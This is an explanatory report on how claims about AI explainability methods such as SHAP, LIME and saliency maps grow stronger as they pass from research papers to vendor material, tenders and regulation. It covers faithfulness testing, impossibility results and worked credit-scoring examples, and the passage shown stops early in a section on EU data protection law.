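# How claims about AI interpretability and explainability grow between research papers, vendor materials, procurement and regulation

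## Explanation methods, the documents that describe them, and what counts as inflation

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to show people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Some systems are simple enough to need little explanation, such as a bank's scorecard that adds points for steady income and subtracts them for missed payments. Most of the systems people now argue about are neural networks, which pass their inputs through thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow that arithmetic from start to finish. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the start of XAI as an organised field to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA set up a programme on explainable AI and the European Union adopted a data protection law that many people read as granting a right to an explanation.

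Companies now sell AI explanation, public bodies ask for it in tenders, and regulators write it into guidance. The underlying findings are mostly narrow. Typically, a method did well on certain models and data, by one measure. Later documents tend to omit these conditions. *Claim inflation* means that a claim becomes stronger as it passes from one document to the next, with no new evidence to support the change. Spotting it takes some knowledge of what the methods produce, which is usually less than their names suggest.

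### What each method gives the reader

An *interpretable model* is simple enough in form that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. Examples include a small decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, and a generalised additive model, which uses a separate curve to convert each input to a value and then adds the values. People can read the model itself instead of relying on a separate explanation that might be wrong. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the central banks' bank), cites work suggesting that people can take in about seven rules or nodes. A tree with four hundred branches would therefore be hard to follow in practice, even though its form is interpretable.

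When a model is too big to read, researchers usually use a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. The explanation may be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model's general behaviour.

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its share in a model's output. LIME calculates these numbers by slightly altering the values in one case many times and fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that case. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an insurance example in which the customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages describe shares in the model's calculation, so the customer cannot learn from them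 what causes accidents or what the premium would have been with a cleaner driving record.

A *saliency map* does a similar job for pictures. It is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most affected the output, according to a particular method. A doctor looking at a chest X-ray might see a warm-coloured patch over one lung. The patch doesn't show how the model used the pixels in that area.

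A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank refused an applicant earning £30,000 but would have lent to the same person if they had earned £45,000. Applicants may well prefer this to a list of weights. There is usually more than one true counterfactual, though, and the bank might also have approved a smaller loan.

Language models add two more families of explanation method. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Because it is in ordinary prose, it looks more like an explanation than anything above, but only experiments can establish whether it matches the computation behind the answer. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a neural network through its internal components and their interactions, and it produces lists and diagrams for specialists. One tool, the sparse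 autoencoder, rewrites the network's internal activity as a long list of "features", few of them active at once, and another procedure attaches a description to each. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that the usual check on such a description tests whether it predicts when the feature will switch on in fresh text, which does not establish the feature's causal role.

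### One word, several definitions

Policy papers mostly use "explainability" and academic ones "interpretability", and neither literature has settled what its word means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected definitions of explainability that regulators and international bodies work with:

- Several US agencies, in 2021: "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs".
- The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor: how far bank staff reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes.
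- The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority: how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.
- The OECD: enabling the people whom an outcome affects to understand, from easy information, how the system reached it.
- The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which speaks of "meaningful explanations": understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how a system decides.

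The BIS paper uses "explainability" for an account of why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for an account of how it did so. IBM makes much the same distinction. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the terms the other way round, as the BIS paper acknowledges in a footnote.

A vendor whose engineers can trace inputs to outputs has an explainable system in the US agencies' sense. A council with the OECD's sense in mind will expect the benefit claimant to understand it. The council then believes something the vendor never tested, even though the vendor's claim was true and its wording hasn't changed. Explainability also has no natural cut-off. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a supervisor's verdict on whether a model is explainable might have to be "yes, to a certain extent", a qualification that marketing material is likely to drop.

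### Who writes the documents, and what a strong claim earns them

A claim about an explanation method usually starts in a research paper, whose authors want readers and funding. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores overstatement in machine learning papers, assumes that authors have reasons to write eye-catching abstracts, and that the resulting claims are rarely false outright but often exceed the evidence. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that the share of papers claiming state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts frequently exceeds 30% at major AI conferences.

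In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) examine what they call "social claims": language about the potential social benefits or technical capabilities of a new method. One example would be a promise, in a paper on feature attribution, that the method will help doctors trust a model. They argue that such claims bring in funding, authority and citations, while the field asks for a score on a shared dataset as evidence. Nobody holds the authors to account when the benefit fails to appear.

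Kou and colleagues expect three defences of this arrangement and answer each. Some researchers will say that social effects are not their job, but there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing. Others would delete the social claims, but reviewers and funders would still infer them. Still others will find the problem too hard and leave it to practitioners, but a path from claim to harm that is unknown today may still be discoverable. Kou and colleagues propose that authors state social claims explicitly and defend them with evidence, as they would any other knowledge claim, perhaps with a diagram linking each claim to its support.

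Kou and colleagues' argument is normative and includes little measurement, and they leave tracing causal links between claims and harms to later work. Their most vivid case is the false arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A vendor and a police force stood between the research literature and that arrest, which is a good reason to follow the documents in between.

Vendor material, the next type of document, includes white papers, product pages and technical summaries for customers. Marketing and product staff write it with some input from engineers, and a strong claim helps sell the product and reassures customers who worry about compliance. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) complain that new laws have prompted companies to market "half-baked" explanation products. They expect firms to spend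 heavily on explainability even where it improves neither accuracy nor safety. They do not count such products, so their criticism is informed opinion. A vendor may also have test results that the original paper lacked, which can justify a stronger claim.

In procurement documents, the buyer writes the requirements and the bidder writes the response. The bidder stands to gain the contract, and the buyer's staff stand to gain a file showing that the product met the requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey of financial firms in which half had only a partial understanding of the AI they used because it came from third parties. They also cite the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, whose standards treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. That rule is sensible, but it gives both the buyer and the bidder a reason to write "fully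 understood".

The legislators, officials and supervisors who write regulatory texts can use a confident sentence about explanation to permit a useful technology without appearing to give up control of it. Such a sentence also gives firms a requirement they can meet. Chung and colleagues fear that the result will be box-ticking. Regulatory texts can avoid this by keeping the conditions stated in the research, as the insurance supervisors' guidance does. It suggests that firms could pair complex models with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, but adds that these tools have limitations and that a simpler model may be the better choice where those limitations matter.

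### The five shifts

A claim about an explanation can grow in five ways:

- what the explanation is about;
- how widely the result holds;
- how certain it is;
- who supposedly understands it;
- what use it supposedly supports.

To apply the definition, a reader compares two documents and checks whether the later one makes a stronger claim on any of the five points. If it does, and there is no new evidence for the stronger claim, the claim has inflated.

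In this invented example, each document makes a broader claim than the one before. A research paper reports: "In 81% of cases across two public datasets, removing the input that our method ranked first changed the model's score more than removing any other input." A vendor builds the method into a hospital product and writes in its white paper: "Our tool shows clinicians what is driving each patient's risk." The vendor's tender response states: "The system tells clinicians and patients what is driving each patient's risk, in terms they understand, so that staff can catch its errors." Later, a supervisory authority's guidance states: "Tools that explain automated decisions ensure effective human oversight."

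| | Research paper | White paper | Tender response | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is about | Which input moves the model's score | What drives the patient's risk ↑ | No change | Automated decisions ↑ |
| How widely it holds | Two public datasets | Every patient ↑ | No change | Every tool of the kind ↑ |
| How certain it is | 81% of cases | Stated flatly ↑ | No change | "Ensure" ↑ |
| Who understands it | Nobody tested | Clinicians ↑ | Clinicians and patients ↑ | Not stated |
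| What use it supports | None | None | Catching errors ↑ | Effective oversight ↑ |

That makes ten upward steps without a new experiment. The first arrow, where the subject changes from a score in the paper to a sick person in the white paper, is probably the easiest to miss. If the vendor had run a trial in which nurses caught more errors with the tool than without it, the tender's line about staff would not count as inflated, even though it would be stronger than anything in the paper. The line about patients would still be inflated.

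### Earlier evidence from health research

Research on how claims grow between documents goes back further in medicine, and it includes counts of exaggerated claims. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases about health-related studies, issued by twenty leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. The researchers coded all three kinds of text on the same scales. The scale for causal language had seven levels, rising through "linked to" and "might increase" to an unqualified "increases". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went beyond its journal article.

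In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. Each pair of news figures in the table gives the share of stories that were exaggerated, first when the press release was exaggerated and then when it was not.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | News, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News, 2014–15 |
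|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% / 17% | 51% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% / 18% | 27% | 82% / 16% |
| Non-human result put in human terms | 36% | 86% / 10% | 21% | 72% / 9% |

In 2011, a third or more of the press releases overstated the research, and journalists added comparatively little exaggeration when the release had none. The odds of exaggerated news were 6.5 times as high when the release exaggerated advice, 20 times as high when it exaggerated a causal claim, and 56 times as high when it presented an animal study as a human one, although the last estimate has a very wide interval (15 to 211). Scientists generally approve these releases, and Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists.

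Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage, either. Exaggerated press releases from 2011 were covered about seven percentage points more often than plain ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the replication found no significant increase. A Dutch study summarised by Bratton and colleagues did find an effect, with exaggerated releases about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

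All of this evidence is correlational, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge. A striking paper might lead the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with nine UK press offices and 312 releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). They suggested more careful causal wording for some releases and an explicit statement about causality for others. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories where the researchers had set out to align the wording, against 52% elsewhere. The difference was small partly because many releases in the comparison group were already careful. Grouping the releases by their final content instead gives 60% against 32%, but that comparison is no longer randomised. Neither comparison found evidence that careful claims reduced news coverage.

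Rates of overstatement can also fall. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found causal overstatement in 28% of relevant releases in early 2014 and 13% in early 2015, just after the Sumner paper came out. They accept that the fall may be due to chance. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, still found that 39 of 61 releases about a brain disease of athletes used stronger causal wording than the abstract, while eight used markedly weaker wording. These counts are rough, because the method averages points for individual words and scores any use of "effect" as causal.

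*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest thing to a figure for AI. It compares findings in papers with the same findings in news stories and tweets. In computer science, the reports were more certain than the papers in 43.5% of pairs, compared with roughly 30% in biology, medicine and psychology. The reports were more general than the papers in 42.9% of pairs and less general in 30.4%. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

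Like a press release, a vendor's white paper is one step from the evidence and carries the authority of people who have seen it. The health studies found much of the growth in claims at that step, but they cannot show how often vendors inflate claims.

### Hard cases

The advice result in the table failed to replicate, probably because of how advice was coded. For example, if a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning would be coded as exaggerated advice because the journal article contained none. Bratton and colleagues concede that writing for different readers often justifies different wording. A simplification is fair if it leads its intended readers to expect no more than the evidence supports. In the hospital example, "on the data tested so far, the tool usually picks out the input that matters most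 to the score" omits the percentage and the method of testing without inflating the claim.

An accurate quotation can still inflate a claim. If the white paper quotes "in 81% of cases" but leaves out the two public datasets, the claim now covers every hospital. Wührl and colleagues give a real case of the same kind. A paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting, and the retelling was about parents and kids. The retelling also turned the correlation into a cause, while hedging with "could". Because this mixture is common, this report judges each of the five shifts separately, and a hedge in one place does not offset a bigger claim in another.

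Sometimes a claim is too strong from the start. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from the activity in one layer, they can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If altering that activity changes refusals, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result justifies claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism.

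In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten papers in this area for a section stating the assumptions their causal claims depend on. None had one, and five offered a validation score instead. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so the count can't be generalized to the field. Medicine has the same problem. Bratton and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of 168 journal articles based on correlational evidence themselves made causal claims.

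A vendor who faithfully copies a claim that the source's own results don't support has not inflated it, because the claim is no stronger in the white paper than in the source. The buyer is still misled, so somebody has to check the source against its results as well as the white paper against the source.

The five shifts apply in the same way to documents written by critics. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation research stretch a finding about particular models into a claim about AI as a class. It gives the invented example of a study that tests one small model with a bare prompt and no tools, then reports that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

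Critics of explanation methods can inflate their claims too. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, and conclude that most such systems "at present" fail to support the understanding that users' trust requires. The review cannot establish that this is still true after five more years of development. The paper's glossary goes further and defines explainable AI so that the explanation is always "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". But a definition cannot settle how closely an explanation follows its model, which researchers can test for each method.

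## Whether an explanation describes the model

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does. Suppose a hospital's X-ray model predicts disease partly from a watermark that one clinic prints on its images. A saliency map that highlighted the watermark would be faithful, though a radiologist would probably call it nonsense. A map that highlighted only the lungs would look much better but hide the model's reliance on the watermark.

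An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes the model, and they list the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP as an example. They suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads a model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend and takes them as real. Inspecting the explanation more closely doesn't help, because anyone who could tell that way whether it was true would already understand the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of tests for explanations, that an odd heatmap may come from a bad explanation or a bad model, and the viewer can't tell which.

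*Stability* means that similar cases get similar explanations. A tool that gave every applicant the same three reasons would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would mostly be wrong. If a model's output jumps at an income of £20,000, a faithful explanation should change abruptly there too. The model's *accuracy*, meaning how often its predictions are right, is a separate matter, since an explanation can correctly describe a model whose predictions are often wrong. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve properties of a good explanation. They treat faithfulness, plausibility and stability as separate properties, which they call correctness, coherence and continuity.

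An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. Studies with human users can therefore measure whether an explanation is useful, but they can't establish that it is faithful.

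Researchers don't always use "faithfulness" in the same sense. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, defines it as the degree to which an explanation reflects true relationships in the data. Li cites Jacovi and Goldberg, and Nauta and colleagues, for this definition, but both papers define faithfulness by reference to the model. Li simulates 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trains five kinds of model on them and gets different SHAP values from each. In two of the five, the two least important inputs swap places. Li takes this as evidence against relying on any single explanation. But if the models have learned slightly different formulas, explanations that are faithful to each model should differ. A lender explaining a refusal needs to describe the model that made the decision. If the lender's compliance file borrowed a claim of "high faithfulness" in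 Li's sense, a claim about the data would become a claim about the model.

### What a Shapley value guarantees

When the Shapley value explains a model, the contributors are the inputs, and the total that they share is the difference between the model's output for the case in question and its output for a *baseline*, which is a reference case or group of cases. The method switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and notes how much the output moves at each switch. It then averages over every possible order of switching. For n inputs, the share of input j is

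φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j. The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

A hypothetical lender calculates risk scores as 10a + 20b + 30ab, where a is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and b is 1 if they have used nearly all of their credit limit. An applicant with both problems scores 60. The table compares this applicant with someone who has neither problem and with someone who is also near the limit but has paid on time.

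| | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score | 0 | 20 |
| Effect of a, switched first | 10 | 40 |
| Effect of a, switched second | 40 | 40 |
| **Shapley value of a** | **25** | **40** |
| Effect of b, switched first | 20 | 0 |
| Effect of b, switched second | 50 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of b** | **35** | **0** |
| Sum of the two values | 60 | 40 |

Both columns are exact, and the model and applicant are the same in each. With the (0,0) baseline, the main reason for the high score is the credit limit, but with the (0,1) baseline it is the missed payment, and the credit limit contributes nothing. The results differ because each column explains why the applicant scores higher than a different person, and both comparisons are reasonable.

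SHAP often uses the training data as its baseline, so its explanation depends on who is in that data. Suppose everyone in it has paid on time and a proportion p of them are near their credit limit. The applicant's SHAP values are then 25 + 15p for the missed payment and 35 − 35p for the credit limit. When p rises above 0.2, the main reason changes from the credit limit to the missed payment.

When a vendor calls these values "exact", the word promises that the software has worked out the formula without approximating. Often it can't do even that, because the number of sets doubles with each added input and passes a million at twenty. The phrase "theoretical guarantee" usually refers to a theorem that Shapley's rule is the only one to meet a short list of conditions:

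- the shares add up to the total;
- an input that never changes the output gets nothing;
- inputs that contribute identically get equal shares;
- the shares for two models added together are the sums of their separate shares.

These conditions cover how to divide a number, but not which baseline to use or what would happen if the applicant changed something. Against the (0,1) baseline, the credit limit has a value of zero. Yet paying down the card would cut the applicant's score from 60 to 10, while undoing the missed payment would only cut it to 20. A vendor who offered the guarantee to a customer wanting to advise applicants would be claiming much more than the theorem proves.

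### How LIME builds its approximation

LIME starts from a different idea, that a complicated model may look simple close to any one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Break the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some parts missing at random.
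3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case. A setting called the width controls how fast it shrinks.
5. Choose a small number of parts, perhaps ten, and fit a linear model to the weighted results.
6. Report that linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

The lender's score shows how much the width matters. Removing problems from the applicant who has both gives only four possible cases. The score is 60 with both problems, 10 with only the missed payment, 20 with only the credit limit problem, and 0 with neither. A straight-line fit that weights all four equally gives 25 for the missed payment and 35 for the credit limit. With a small width, the weights fall off steeply, so the case with neither problem hardly counts and the coefficients approach 40 and 50. The width can also be too small.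 *s-LIME* (2022) describes an example in which almost all the weight fell on the original case and the fitted model predicted a constant.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly curved even near the case being explained. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain. They also suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user that estimate, which would be sensible for a product to do.

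The LIME paper's abstract says the method faithfully explains the predictions of "any classifier". LIME does run on any classifier, because it needs only the outputs, but the paper measures faithfulness on just two kinds of model, logistic regression and decision trees, which sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. The researchers limited both models to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words each model used. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average, which is a good result, but on easy models. The paper also ran simulations with random forests and other harder models, but these tested whether a simulated user would trust the right predictions. The abstract therefore claimed more than the paper had measured, before any vendor had read it.

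### Testing an explanation without an answer key

Outside such restricted experiments, nobody has a list of the factors that actually determine a model's output, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. They create data in which only certain inputs can matter and check whether the explanation identifies those inputs. They also damage the model and check whether the explanation changes.

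Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used the last approach in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image model's learned numbers with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing learned remained. They redrew the saliency map at each stage and compared it with the original. In another test, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. That model had learned nothing general about what the pictures showed, so its maps ought to have looked different from a normal model's.

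Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that works from the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the network, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model. In the maps from two other methods, one of them integrated gradients, the bird in the test picture remained visible after much of the network had been randomized. By then the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original, but a viewer could easily have missed the change.

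*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version that uses images with several objects. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing was never strong evidence for a method either, since a map can change when the model changes and still be wrong. Nauta and colleagues therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient.

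Researchers still use the check, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image model and found that the maps changed a good deal after randomisation. The paper says this suggests the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the check can only show that the maps depend on what the model has learned.

### When methods disagree

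Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 said they almost always ran another explanation when they were unsure about one, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. All 25 worked for American technology or finance companies and used these tools regularly, so the figures don't describe the profession at large.

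Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six explanation methods on models trained with four public datasets. They compared which inputs the methods ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They did not compare raw values, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are different quantities.

The results varied widely by type of data. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position. But for photographs divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Two gradient methods working pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

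Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is faulty. The two columns in the lender's table give different main reasons, but each is a correct answer to a different question. Users rarely know which question a tool's output answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they handled such conflicts, 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as having a favourite method, or to not knowing. Agreement between methods doesn't prove them right either, because they can share a weakness.

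*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. These models might be easier to explain, but the methods might also agree on explanations that are not faithful to the model. A vendor who reported high agreement would therefore still need to test for faithfulness separately.

### The impossibility theorems

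*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) gives the most general result against feature attribution. It concerns methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the values it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would have had alone.

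Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can learn from such values about the model's behaviour near one case, such as whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if one input rose slightly. Their main theorem is that no rule for answering from the values alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In their notation, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, which means that the false-alarm rate a user must allow for is at least as high as the rate of correct detection they can count on. Random guessing makes the two rates equal.

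In the simplest case, a model with one input, completeness requires the value to equal the output for this case minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's outputs far from this case can change that average, and so the value, without changing the outputs nearby. A model whose output rises as the input increases at this point can therefore receive the same value as one whose output falls.

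The theorem depends on conditions:

- The input can vary over a continuous range around the case. The proof would also extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline includes something outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to have the local behaviour in question and to bend elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size qualify, while linear models don't, and for them most attribution methods give the right answer.
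- The user has no further knowledge about the data or the training that would rule out the awkward models.

The guarantee also covers the worst case across the family of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about any particular trained network. A critic who wrote that "SHAP is no better than chance" would omit most of these conditions.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. To find each model's true local behaviour, they changed one input at a time and recorded how the model responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in nearly every test. Simpler local methods, including LIME and plain gradients, did much better on some of the tables, but no method worked well on images. These are old teaching datasets,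 and none of the tests involved a commercial credit tool.

The paper gives an example from cancer research, where a 2021 study inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry rules for clinical trials had no effect on patients' survival as measured by the hazard ratio. The theorem means that this inference isn't safe in general. It is the same mistake as taking the zero in the lender's table to mean that the credit limit doesn't matter.

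Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the question first, then test it by changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a fairly smooth model responds to any of ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of catching a real response. The number of runs needed rises very steeply as more inputs vary together. For the lender's two-input score, one extra run is enough to answer the question about the credit limit.

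*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that it is unsurprising for a linear summary to fail on a highly non-linear model. This understates the theorem, whose counterexamples can be quite simple curves. *Sum-of-Parts* then proves a different result, that a single group of correlated inputs can be enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes giving values to groups of inputs instead of to each one separately. This handles inputs that act together, as the missed payment and the credit limit do in the 30ab term, but somebody still has to choose the baseline.

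Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added tests without settling which to use. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups and found no agreed standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, notes that different proxies for faithfulness can lead to different conclusions depending on the task and model, and calls validation an open problem. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim that "our explanations are faithful" unless the vendor names the test, the model and the data.

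### Claims that start out too strong

The LIME abstract is one of many such cases. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked sensible. Examples chosen by a method's inventor can show little more than that the method sometimes produces plausible output.

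Quantitative evaluation, which 58% of the papers had, isn't always better at showing whether an explanation describes the model. Many papers measured just one property, often coherence, meaning plausibility. The share of papers relying on anecdotes fell over the period, so anyone citing the one-in-three figure should include its dates.

More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only about 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The survey records what papers claim to have done, so it doesn't show how many of the faithfulness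 tests were any good.

The same paper, which appeared in July 2026, proposes a five-point checklist for research on explanations:

- The paper defines precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom.
- Its claims are *falsifiable*: some experiment could show them to be wrong.
- It tests faithfulness in a way that fits its stated aim, and doesn't treat a picture as proof.
- It describes a concrete use, where "helps trust" is too vague to count.
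- It evaluates the method with people in the intended setting, or uses a substitute test that researchers have validated for that task.

The falsifiability point would do the most to slow claim inflation. A buyer can't tell what result would count against "Our tool shows clinicians what is driving each patient's risk." A buyer with access to the model could spend an afternoon checking a more specific claim, such as "Removing the top-ranked input changes the score more than removing any other, in at least 80% of cases at this hospital." Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote the list for researchers, and they accept that no single paper may meet all five points. They also consider the objection that agreed foundations could grow out of informal methods, since in deep learning the methods came before the theory. They reply that deep learning could advance before its theory did because accuracy scores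 showed steady progress, and that explanation research has no comparable signal.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test claims of built-in interpretability by the same standards as post-hoc explanations. They cite the example of attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Some researchers had taken those weights as a ready-made explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

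### Faithful enough for a purpose

Defenders of these methods can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that every explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Afroogh and colleagues use this point to object to the whole field, arguing that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would simply be the model. Ribeiro and colleagues had said nearly the same thing when they introduced LIME, but concluded only that an explanation should at least be faithful near the case being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They want researchers to ask whether a method is *sufficiently* faithful for a given use, and to measure this by model and task, or even for particular kinds of input.

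A survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that people can find explanation tools valuable without knowing whether the explanations are right. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 44% said explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. But 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and probably attracted enthusiasts.

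In debugging, an explanation may be useful even if it doesn't describe the model faithfully. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. A developer who sees a high value on a patient's ID number can remove the ID and retrain the model to find out whether it mattered. If it didn't, the developer has lost some time. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention that faithfulness may not be needed at all when somebody only wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer.

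This defence holds only for the stated purpose, and only with evidence that the explanation serves it. Evidence that the values help engineers find bugs doesn't show that they give a refused applicant the real reasons. The applicant can't retrain the model to check. If they spend six months fixing the wrong part of their finances, they will probably find out only when the lender refuses them again.

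## What laws on explanation require

A loan applicant who gets a misleading explanation can't test the lender's model, but may have a legal right to a better answer. Some rules require a company to explain a decision to the person it affects. Others concern what a developer tells its business customers, or how well a bank understands its own models. None of the rules covered here requires a particular explanation method.

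### Data protection law in the EU

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Lawyers long disagreed about whether a company had to explain the person's own case or only describe the system in general terms.

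In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Before the ruling, credit agencies could argue that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them because they only calculated scores and left the loan decision to the lender.

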